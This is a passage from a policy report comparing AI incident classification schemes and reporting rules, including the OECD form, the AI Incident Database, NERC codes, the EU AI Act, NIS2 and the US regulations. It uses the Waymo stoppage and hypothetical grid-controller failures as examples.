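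Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned these definitions into a form with 29 fields. They collected 88 candidate fields from four existing systems, kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 others. Only seven are mandatory: the title, description, supporting material, submitter, severity, type of harm, and the AI system's relation to the incident. Optional fields cover the system's level of autonomy, any interaction between several AI systems, and steps to reproduce the incident. The form has no field for how confident the reporter is or whether the failure is new. A reporter who doesn't know how the AI contributed can choose "other" and explain, but the form has no "unknown" option.

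The AI Incident Database relies mainly on public reports, whose writers seldom know the technical cause of a failure. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a taxonomy for this situation. Coders label what the system was meant to do, the technology it used, and the technical causes of its failure. They mark each label "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in a report, and can explain their reasoning in a comment. They can also create a new label if none fits.

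In the first trial, expert coders labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 3.8 technical causes and marked 51% of all their labels as only "potential". The results are better read as lists of possible causes than as diagnoses, though the "potential" labels do make the uncertainty visible.

After labelling the system's goal, coders look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use them as a guide to the likely technology and causes. This is sensible when a report contains few details, but it biases coders toward causes already in the database, which could make new failures harder to recognise.

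For the North American grid, NERC uses two schemes. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) sorts events into five categories, mainly by their effect on the grid. Category 5, for example, is an unintended loss of at least 10,000 megawatts of demand or generation. Operators can also report events that meet none of the thresholds, and these become "category 0".

NERC's *ERO Cause Code Assignment Process* (2020) tells analysts to assign cause codes last, after the analysis, because choosing them too early can bias the investigation. Each code has up to three levels. In A2B6C04, an example from Texas RE's *Reliability 201*, A2 means an equipment or material problem, B6 narrows it to something defective, failed or contaminated, and C04 specifies that the part reached the end of its normal life.

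NERC handles unknown causes better than the other schemes. Instead of a single "unknown", it has separate AZ codes for when the report describes what happened but not why, when a further report is due, and when exhaustive testing found no cause. Examples of the last include a digital relay that failed in a way its supplier had not anticipated and that thousands of tests could not reproduce, and a control system whose restart deleted the logs. A learned controller whose failed policy somebody had overwritten would also fit there.

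| | OECD form | Goals, methods and failures taxonomy | NERC event categories | NERC cause codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in control | Yes, with optional autonomy level | AI involvement assumed; the goal gives its task | No | No |
| Mechanism | Broad types | Technical causes | Mostly not | Up to three levels |
| Operating conditions | Mostly free text | Free text | Mostly not | Tags such as ice or maintenance |
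| Confidence | No | "Known" or "potential" | No | No |
| Unknown cause | "Other", with explanation | "Potential" labels | Category doesn't depend on it | AZ codes |

The 2020 edition of NERC's codes includes codes for software failures and control-system errors, but none of them identifies a learned controller. An analyst therefore could not use the codes to count failures of learned controllers, even if every one had been reported and correctly coded.

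### Coding the San Francisco stoppage

Waymo's cars stopped during the December 2025 power cut mainly because they sent more confirmation requests than remote staff could answer in time. This makes the stoppage a useful test of incident classifications.

On the OECD form, the stoppage counts as an incident because it disrupted transport, and the AI system counts as a "contributing factor". Perset and colleagues illustrate that option with an AI traffic system that adds to congestion during an emergency. The coder could also tick the box for interaction between several AI systems and explain briefly, although the cars interacted only by competing for the same staff.

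The autonomy field records the *maximum* level of autonomy. A robotaxi normally drives with no human involved, so the correct entry is "human-out-of-the-loop", which leaves out the people whose overload caused the backlog. The incident report includes that mechanism only if the reporter explains it in the text.

The AI Incident Database preserves the failure in the text of its record. The summary of incident 1326, on the database's *San Francisco drivers* page, describes cars requesting remote confirmation "at scale" and the delays adding to gridlock. The record also links to Waymo's explanation.

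Under Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy, a coder could create a label such as "overload of human confirmation" and mark it "known", because Waymo has confirmed the backlog. But the taxonomy covers technical causes, and a shortage of remote staff is partly organisational, so a strict coder might leave it out. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents usually have several kinds of cause and planned to add other perspectives.

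NERC's schemes cover the grid, so they would not include stalled cars. In a comparable grid failure, a storm might cause learned controllers at hundreds of substations to request confirmation from a control room for unusual switching, all at once. If staff lost effective control for at least 30 minutes, the event could fall into category 1h, loss of monitoring or control at a control centre.

The analyst could then plausibly assign both "insufficient manpower to support identified goal/objective" and "system interactions not considered or identified" as cause codes, but NERC allows only one root cause per event. If the analyst chooses the manpower code as the root cause, the event is counted with ordinary understaffing, and the obvious remedy is to hire people. The interactions code would suggest changing the confirmation rule instead.

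| Fact | OECD form | AI Incident Database | NERC codes (grid equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI was in control | Coded | Coded | Free text |
| An outside event triggered the requests | Free text | Free text | Coded |
| Staff could not keep up | Free text | New label or free text | Coded |
| Many copies of one rule competed for the same staff | Partly coded | New label or free text | Partly coded |
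| The rule was a precaution that had worked in smaller emergencies | Free text | Free text | Free text |

The last row is the most useful warning for another operator, but none of the schemes has a category for it.

### How new categories arise

A new category often begins as a group of entries under "other". When NERC's coders choose "other failed equipment", they have to write down what the equipment was. NERC periodically reviews these comments for patterns, adds new types to the list, and moves the old events out of "other". It expanded the equipment list this way in 2016. In its annual reviews, NERC can add or clarify cause codes but never remove them, so an old code can still be looked up years later.

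This procedure finds only failures that coders recognised as a poor fit. If they had filed the overloaded confirmations under "insufficient manpower", nobody reading the "other" pile would see them. Clustering software can help by converting each written description into a list of numbers and grouping reports whose numbers are close, regardless of how they were coded. Reports of "confirmation timed out" and "operator queue full" might form a group even if one coder had blamed staffing and another had blamed software. A person still has to check whether the grouped reports share a mechanism or only use similar words. Clustering is better at finding a new failure mode after several cases than at the first, because the first case has no similar reports to be grouped with.

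Adding a category can also distort trends in the statistics. Suppose a database receives 60 "human error" incidents and 20 "other" incidents every year. In the fifth year, its managers add "overload of human confirmation", which takes eight incidents from "human error" and four from "other". Human error seems to have fallen by 13%, although only the categories have changed. Recoding the first four years removes the false trend, but only if the old descriptions contain enough detail. This is a strong reason to keep the passage behind each label, as Pittaras and McGregor do.

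Sometimes a single large event is enough to prompt action on a new kind of failure. After a transmission line fault in July 2024, equipment belonging to large, voltage-sensitive customers such as data centres disconnected them from the grid, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. Grid operators had not anticipated this, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC formed a task force in October 2024, published an incident review and issued an alert in September 2025, according to McCurry (2026), *Expert Panel on Large Load Tools and Efforts*.

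The recognition came from a written review of one event, not from a trend in the codes, and it did not solve the problem. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that on July 22, 2026, data centres in Virginia switched to backup power after a similar fault, and the grid lost roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand. No learned controller is known to have been involved in either event, but the two events show how long it can take to put a working remedy in place after a new failure.

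At least one NERC event category is defined partly by how the failure happens. It applies when control systems interrupt 500 megawatts or more of solar, wind or battery output in response to a grid disturbance, with no fault in the inverters. The solar losses during the 2016 Blue Cut fire closely fit this description, so those losses or the similar ones that followed probably led NERC to create the category.

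A new failure mechanism may never receive a cause code if it first appears in a minor event. MRO's *Event Analysis*, from a regional reliability body in the Midwest, describes root cause analysis and cause coding as steps for more significant events. The May restarts at the pumping station would be minor events of this kind, and they were the operator's best warning.

### Would two coders choose the same category?

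Trends are meaningful only if different coders would classify the same incident the same way. NERC lists this as one of the goals of its cause codes, but a stated goal doesn't show how often coders actually agree. Pittaras and McGregor suggested minimum levels of agreement between coders for later, research-grade versions of their data.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news reports, has at least one label that contradicts the OECD's own definitions. *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025) describes a car that drove into a police scene and a car that went to a golf course instead of a soccer field. The published reasoning is that no direct harm was reported but the potential for it was evident, and that the event is "therefore" an incident rather than a hazard. The OECD defines an event with potential but no actual harm as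 a hazard. One mistaken label doesn't establish an error rate, but anyone counting the monitor's incidents should check how common such mistakes are.

Simple percentages can hide disagreement about rare categories. Suppose two coders each read 100 incidents and each call four of them new, but they agree on only one. They also agree that 93 are not new, so their overall agreement is 94%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

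κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.94. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.923, because two coders who each picked four incidents at random would nearly always agree that an incident was not new. Kappa is therefore about 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A database that published only the 94% would look reliable, although its coders disagreed on six of the seven incidents that either considered new.

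Review can correct some of these errors. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) covers cases where the grid's protective equipment operated incorrectly. A group of specialists reviews the coded reports every quarter, and operators then resubmit them with clarifications and corrections.

Language models could greatly reduce the work of coding incident reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Mylius used them in 2024 to infer candidate causes from incident reports and build fault trees. But high overall accuracy would not show that a model can recognise new failures. Suppose a model must assign each of 1,000 reports to a category from a fixed list, and ten of the reports describe a new mechanism that fits none of the categories. If the model sorts 98% of the other reports correctly, its overall accuracy is about 97%, even though it misfiles all ten new ones.

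An option for "none of these" would make the model more useful. If it chose that option for 2% of about 1,000 familiar reports and for eight of ten new ones, a person would have about 28 reports to read, eight of them new. These numbers are hypothetical, but developers could measure the real ones by removing a known category from the list and checking how the model classifies the reports that belong to it.

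### Keeping the trend and the detail

Fixed categories make incident reports easier to compare. ReliabilityFirst could compare equipment errors from 2020 to 2024 because reports used defined categories and causes throughout. GE Vernova's *Cause Codes*, a manual for equipment-monitoring software, advises customers not to create their own codes beyond those from NERC or its Canadian counterpart. If every plant invented codes, nobody could add up the results. But a plant with a new failure has to describe it in old terms until someone revises the central list, and revisions can be slow. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD deliberated for over 18 months on its definitions of incident and hazard alone.

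Fixed lists of categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of AI technologies written before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But constantly revising a list makes it hard to compare incidents from different years. Open-ended descriptions avoid both problems, but they have to be sorted before anyone can count them.

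The sensible compromise is to keep a short, stable list of categories for counting and to store the evidence needed to reclassify cases later. Sidhu and colleagues' proposed report form partly does this. Reporters first describe what the system did, without explaining why, and then list suspected causes separately, with "unknown" as an option. They also mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. The form has no such mark for each suspected cause, so adding Pittaras and McGregor's "known" and "potential" labels would help.

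Databases also need a consistent way to count a failure that recurs, and Sidhu and colleagues ask whether it should count as one incident or many. A database could do both by numbering events and failure modes separately. The times Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses would then have many event numbers and at least two provisional failure-mode numbers, which coders could merge or split as investigators learned more.

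None of this records whether anyone thought the failure was new. A separate novelty field could do so, provided that coders had to state the basis for their answer. For San Francisco, it might contain:

| Part of the field | Entry |
|---|---|
| New compared with what? | Waymo's experience at this scale |
| Basis | Waymo's statement that the rule had worked in smaller outages |
| Hazard analysis | Not public, so not checked |
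| Similar mechanisms elsewhere | Sudden peaks in demand at call centres |
| Would a known remedy have helped? | Probably: planning staff capacity for peak demand |
| Confidence | Backlog known; novelty estimated |

The field for precedents should distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "did not search", because a blank could mean either. It also needs the date of the search, since a failure with no known precedents in December may have three by March, once other operators have checked their logs.

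Such a field would add work to forms that people already leave incomplete, which is why Perset and colleagues made most of their fields optional. Operators might also call a failure new to suggest that nobody could have foreseen it, or call it familiar to avoid attention. Requiring a stated basis for either label makes both harder, because another coder can repeat the search. To limit the work, a database could require the full entry only when a coder chooses "other", the cause is unknown, or a known remedy was in place and did not prevent the failure.

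## Which new failures must be reported, to whom and how soon?

Under the main reporting rules in the European Union and the United States, whether an operator must report a failure depends on how much harm it did, how many customers it affected, or whether somebody attacked the system. Novelty is not a criterion, so a learned controller can fail in a new way without its operator having to report it.

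### What the EU AI Act counts as serious

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk list for infrastructure covers AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, though AI in some of their equipment may count as high-risk under product-safety laws.

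A learned controller may not count as a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. The policy at the invented pumping station runs the pumps, so it is arguably necessary. On that reading, the policy might not be high-risk, even though a guard layer that used AI would be.

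In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the definition. Under its explanatory text, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a task do not qualify, so a vendor could argue that a pump controller sold to save energy is outside the Act. But the law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), reads the amended Act as still covering systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, which might well include a controller that can leave a town without water.

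The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" excludes most outages. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, gives examples of irreversible disruption, including contaminated water, permanently lost records, and a disabled substation that would take years to replace. A power cut that ends the same day normally involves none of these, so even a national blackout like Spain's in 2025 might not count as a serious disruption of infrastructure. Any deaths it caused could still make it a serious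 incident.

The draft's test for property is much easier to meet than the one for infrastructure. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If both tests are applied literally, the burned-out motor at the pumping station could count as serious damage even though a day without electricity for a whole country could fail the infrastructure test.

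DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also raises the question of how anyone could apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly. The vagueness matters because the company whose system failed is the first to judge whether the failure was serious.

### Two, ten and fifteen days

Article 73 of the Act sets the deadlines. The duty to report falls mainly on the provider, normally the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. It must report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened.

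| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

The periods are maximums and start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The provider must generally report as soon as it has established that the AI probably contributed, but after a death, suspicion is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the draft guidance, the provider should send an initial report if it is still unknown after two days whether a disruption is irreversible.

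Incomplete reports are particularly useful for new failures. On the morning after the pump motor burned out, the only available explanation, a faulty level sensor, was wrong. A provider that can write "cause unknown" has less reason to blame the first broken part somebody finds. But if nobody connects a failure to the AI system, the provider will not report it, because an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI led to the harm.

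Under the draft, a deployer, such as a utility, that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours, and also the authorities. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations.

The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, which could leave an important kind of failure unreported. If a plant operator gave a wrong answer to a learned controller's query, as a remote worker did with the Waymo car in Austin, the provider might argue that the incident was a user error, even if the controller should never have needed the answer.

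#### Preserving the failed system

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs. Retraining the controller's policy would almost certainly count as such an alteration.

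The provider must inform the authorities but does not need their permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long. But the rule is too narrow to protect most of the evidence about new failures. It doesn't apply to near misses, so engineers could overwrite the policy after the night in May when the pumps restarted seven times without damage. A policy that keeps learning in service could also change before anyone recognises the incident, unless the operator saves each version automatically.

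### The exception for infrastructure

Article 73 of the AI Act has an exception that could exclude most infrastructure failures. If the provider of a system on the high-risk list is already subject to EU rules with equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The draft guidance applies this exception to all the infrastructure sectors on the list, because two other EU laws already cover them:

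- **NIS2**, a cybersecurity directive, requires operators to report events that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption of their services. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that.
- **The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER)** requires operators that governments have designated as critical to report, within 24 hours, incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service or could do so.

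The draft gives the example of an AI system that decides whose power to cut in a shortage and systematically chooses low-income areas. The provider would have to report this discrimination under Article 73, but would not have to report the same system destroying a substation if no discrimination was involved. The two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents would then apply to very few of them.

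This interpretation is open to challenge. The exception concerns *providers* that are subject to equivalent rules, but the company with duties under NIS2 or CER is often the utility that bought the system, and some vendors have no such duties. The draft also states elsewhere that an incident reported under NIS2 should count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. It doesn't explain why this classification matters if nobody has to report the incident as serious.

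The other laws are not obviously equivalent either. They are better suited to finding new failures in one respect, because they cover some events that could have caused disruption but didn't. But NIS2 reports go to national cybersecurity teams or sector authorities, and neither law specifically requires the operator to state whether an AI system was in control. The final NIS2 report must give the likely root cause, so a learned controller would appear in it only if the operator had already traced the failure to the controller.

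A third EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals only with security. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A policy that mishandles cold weather when no attacker is involved probably falls outside this law.

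Driverless cars are outside Article 73 for a different reason. The draft explains that AI built into motor vehicles comes under vehicle law instead.

### Has the European duty begun?

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26 and took comments until November 7, according to its announcement *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's website still had only the draft in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The broad exception for infrastructure is therefore still a proposed interpretation.

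The starting date is also confusing because the 2026 amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk AI but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It moved the main rules to December 2, 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu continued to list August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73.

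In practice, Article 73 probably doesn't bind infrastructure companies until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply before then. Article 111 supports this reading. Under it, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in service before that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. This reading is an inference from the wording, so a cautious provider might choose to start reporting serious incidents now.

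Article 111 could also keep older controllers outside the Act for years. The amendment's explanatory text extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030.

If retraining a policy counts as a significant change in its design, retraining an old controller would bring it under the full Act. Waymo's August 2025 software release created a failure mode that earlier releases didn't have, which is a good reason to count it. But if every retraining counted, vendors would have a reason to leave known flaws in place.

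### American rules on power, vehicles and cyberattacks

The size of a disturbance mainly determines whether US utilities must report it. NERC's standard EOP-004 requires them to report certain events within 24 hours of recognising them, or by the end of the next business day if that is later. These include an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand (200 for smaller companies) for 15 minutes or more during an emergency on the high-voltage grid, and a complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for at least 30 minutes.

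Utilities send Form DOE-417 to the US Department of Energy and can also use it for their NERC report. They must report the most urgent events, including an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes, within one hour. They have six hours to report an outage that affects more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. The form's list of causes includes "unknown" and "other" but has no entry for a learned controller.

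For automated vehicles, a crash triggers the duty to report. Under NHTSA's standing general order, as amended in June 2025, companies must report the more serious crashes within five days, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They must report less serious crashes monthly if property damage exceeds $1,000. The order covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the reports do record automated control. But none of the school-bus events behind Waymo's December 2025 recall involved a collision, so this order did not require Waymo to report them.

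The federal order also doesn't cover a car that stalls without hitting anything, but California has separate rules for such cases. Its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, decided in November 2024 to include stoppages in the data that companies must file regularly. The California DMV has moved to require data on vehicles that become immobilised in traffic. Since July 2026, a state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These rules could capture failures like the San Francisco stoppage, though periodic filings are too slow to warn another city during the same storm.

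The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026, so operators need to check whether the rule applies to them yet. Even when the rule is in force, the law covers events that compromise a computer system without lawful authority, which excludes a bad decision that a learned controller makes on its own.

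#### New York's audit

New York state regulators have started to collect information about utilities' use of AI before anything goes wrong. They launched an audit of gas, water and electric utilities on September 17, 2026, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. They warned that increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

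New York utilities will have to report on their AI operations twice a year, under one of the first requirements of its kind in the country, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among utilities' growing uses of AI.

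News coverage of the launch gives no findings and describes reports about AI use, not about individual failures. The information could still be valuable, because regulators can't estimate how often learned controllers fail without knowing how many there are, and they can't warn the other users of a faulty controller without knowing who they are.

#### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does the report identify AI control? |
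|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | One of four kinds of grave harm | Provider, to national regulator | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes |
| NIS2 | Actual or possible severe disruption | Operator, to cybersecurity team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Only if given as a cause |
| CER | Actual or possible significant disruption | Critical operator, to national authority | 24 hours | Not specifically |
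| EOP-004 | Large grid disturbances | Utility, to NERC and others | 24 hours or next business day | No |
| DOE-417 | Large outages, attacks, emergencies | Utility, to Department of Energy | 1 or 6 hours for most urgent events | Only in free text |
| NHTSA order | Crashes | Manufacturer or operator, to NHTSA | 5 days or monthly | Yes |
| California stoppage data | Stalled robotaxis | Company, to Public Utilities Commission | Periodic | Yes |
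| CIRCIA, once in effect | Substantial cyber incidents | Operator, to CISA | 72 hours | Not as a trigger |
| New York reports | AI use | Utility, to state regulator | Twice a year | Yes |

### A 20-minute outage with no known cause

Suppose a utility uses a learned controller to adjust the voltage in part of its network. One evening the controller raises the voltage too far, and protective equipment disconnects 30,000 customers. Staff switch to the conventional controller and restore power after 20 minutes. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The next day, the engineers still can't explain why the learned controller raised the voltage too far.

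If each customer was using 2 kilowatts, the network lost 60 megawatts of demand, a fifth of the usual US reporting threshold of 300 megawatts. The outage also affected too few customers, for too short a time, to meet the Department of Energy's other test. NERC and the department would probably receive no report. A state regulator might receive one, since states have their own outage rules, but it would not necessarily learn that an AI system was in control.

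The outage would also add 600,000 customer-minutes to the utility's annual reliability statistics. If the utility has a million customers, the average time without power rises by 0.6 minutes per customer that year, and nobody could recognise a new failure mode from that figure.

In the EU, the outage would not meet the AI Act's infrastructure test, because staff reversed it in 20 minutes. It might be reportable under NIS2 or CER, depending on how the country defines a severe or significant disruption. The unknown cause is a strong argument for reporting it, because if the same policy runs at 40 other substations, the utility can't rule out a much larger outage if the same conditions recur.

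Small changes to the case would make it reportable, even if the controller made the same mistake. The AI Act entries below assume that the reporting duty has taken effect and that the infrastructure exception doesn't apply.

| Change | Report |
|---|---|
| 60,000 customers lose power for 70 minutes | Department of Energy, within six hours |
| 150,000 customers (300 megawatts) lose power for 20 minutes | Department of Energy, within one hour, and probably NERC |
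| Staff find signs of a cyberattack | Department of Energy, within hours |
| A patient dies when a home ventilator stops | EU national regulator, within 10 days |
| The high voltage destroys a transformer that takes three years to replace | EU national regulator, within two days |
| A guard layer blocks the command and nobody loses power | None of the US federal rules; possibly NIS2 or CER in the EU |

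The last case would be the cheapest one to learn from, and it is the least likely to reach anyone outside the utility.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a separate system for events that did no harm. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, adds reports to a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

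People have good reasons to take part. The FAA may not use the reports to punish those who file them, unless they involve an accident or a crime. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by filing within ten days. It also helps that NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects the reports.

Reporting near misses could reveal a flaw sooner than reporting only harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the same flaw in a learned controller produces a dangerous command 20 times a year across an industry, and guard layers stop 99 of every 100. A rule based on harm would produce about one report every five years, with an 18% chance of one in the first year. If operators reported just a tenth of the stopped commands as near misses, there would be about two reports a year and an 86% chance of at least one in the first year.

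Copying the aviation system is difficult for three reasons. First, operators can only report near misses they notice. Second, voluntary reports can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Third, anonymity is much harder to protect. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing runway sign, but a report about a learned controller on a butadiene column could have come from only a few plants.

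An independent body could reduce this last problem by publishing only the mechanism, such as "the policy orders full speed when the electricity price is negative", and leaving out the type of plant. It could also wait until it had several similar reports. Waiting would protect the operator but leave others exposed, so urgent warnings might have to go directly to users of the same controller.

### Objections to wider reporting

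#### Cost

A single failure can already require several reports under different EU laws, and the first deadlines fall while staff are still restoring service. A small water company may have only one engineer on duty. This burden is a good reason to combine forms and keep the first report short, but a weaker reason not to report at all. ENISA explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers file once on a shared platform, which passes the information to the relevant authorities. Most of the remaining work is the investigation, which a careful operator would do anyway.

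#### Liability

Companies may fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. The Commission states in its template for reports about general-purpose AI models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But that template belongs to a different part of the Act, and such a statement wouldn't necessarily stop an injured person from using the reported facts in court.

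Stronger protection would encourage more reports, but it could also shield negligence. The aviation system limits this risk by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. A similar limit would suit learned controllers. An operator could be protected for promptly reporting a near miss, but lose that protection by later ignoring the same problem.

#### Secrecy

Detailed reports could help attackers find weak points in a grid or help competitors copy a controller. Regulators and other operators need more detail than the public does, so full reports can stay confidential while the public gets a summary of the failure mechanism. But companies may label too much as confidential. For example, the total number of Waymo's school-bus incidents is secret, although publishing it would not help anyone attack a car.

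#### Too many reports

The draft guidance justifies focusing on serious incidents on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Reporting every near miss could have that effect. In Malik's simulated power grid, a shield blocked about 12 commands in every 200 steps. At one step a minute, one controller would produce about 90 near misses a day.

But the first aim listed in the same draft is an early-warning system for harmful patterns, and authorities will receive few early warnings if they hear only about deaths and irreversible damage. A better rule would have operators report the first near miss from each failure mechanism, and afterwards only a periodic total. They could also report any failure of a learned controller that they still can't explain after, for example, two weeks. Operators would then file one report for the 30,000-customer outage,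 and would include 90 blocked commands with the same known cause only in the periodic total.

Operators could abuse this filter by describing every failure so broadly that it matched an old one. To catch this, regulators would need to check a sample of the original logs, which they can do only if the rules require operators to keep them.
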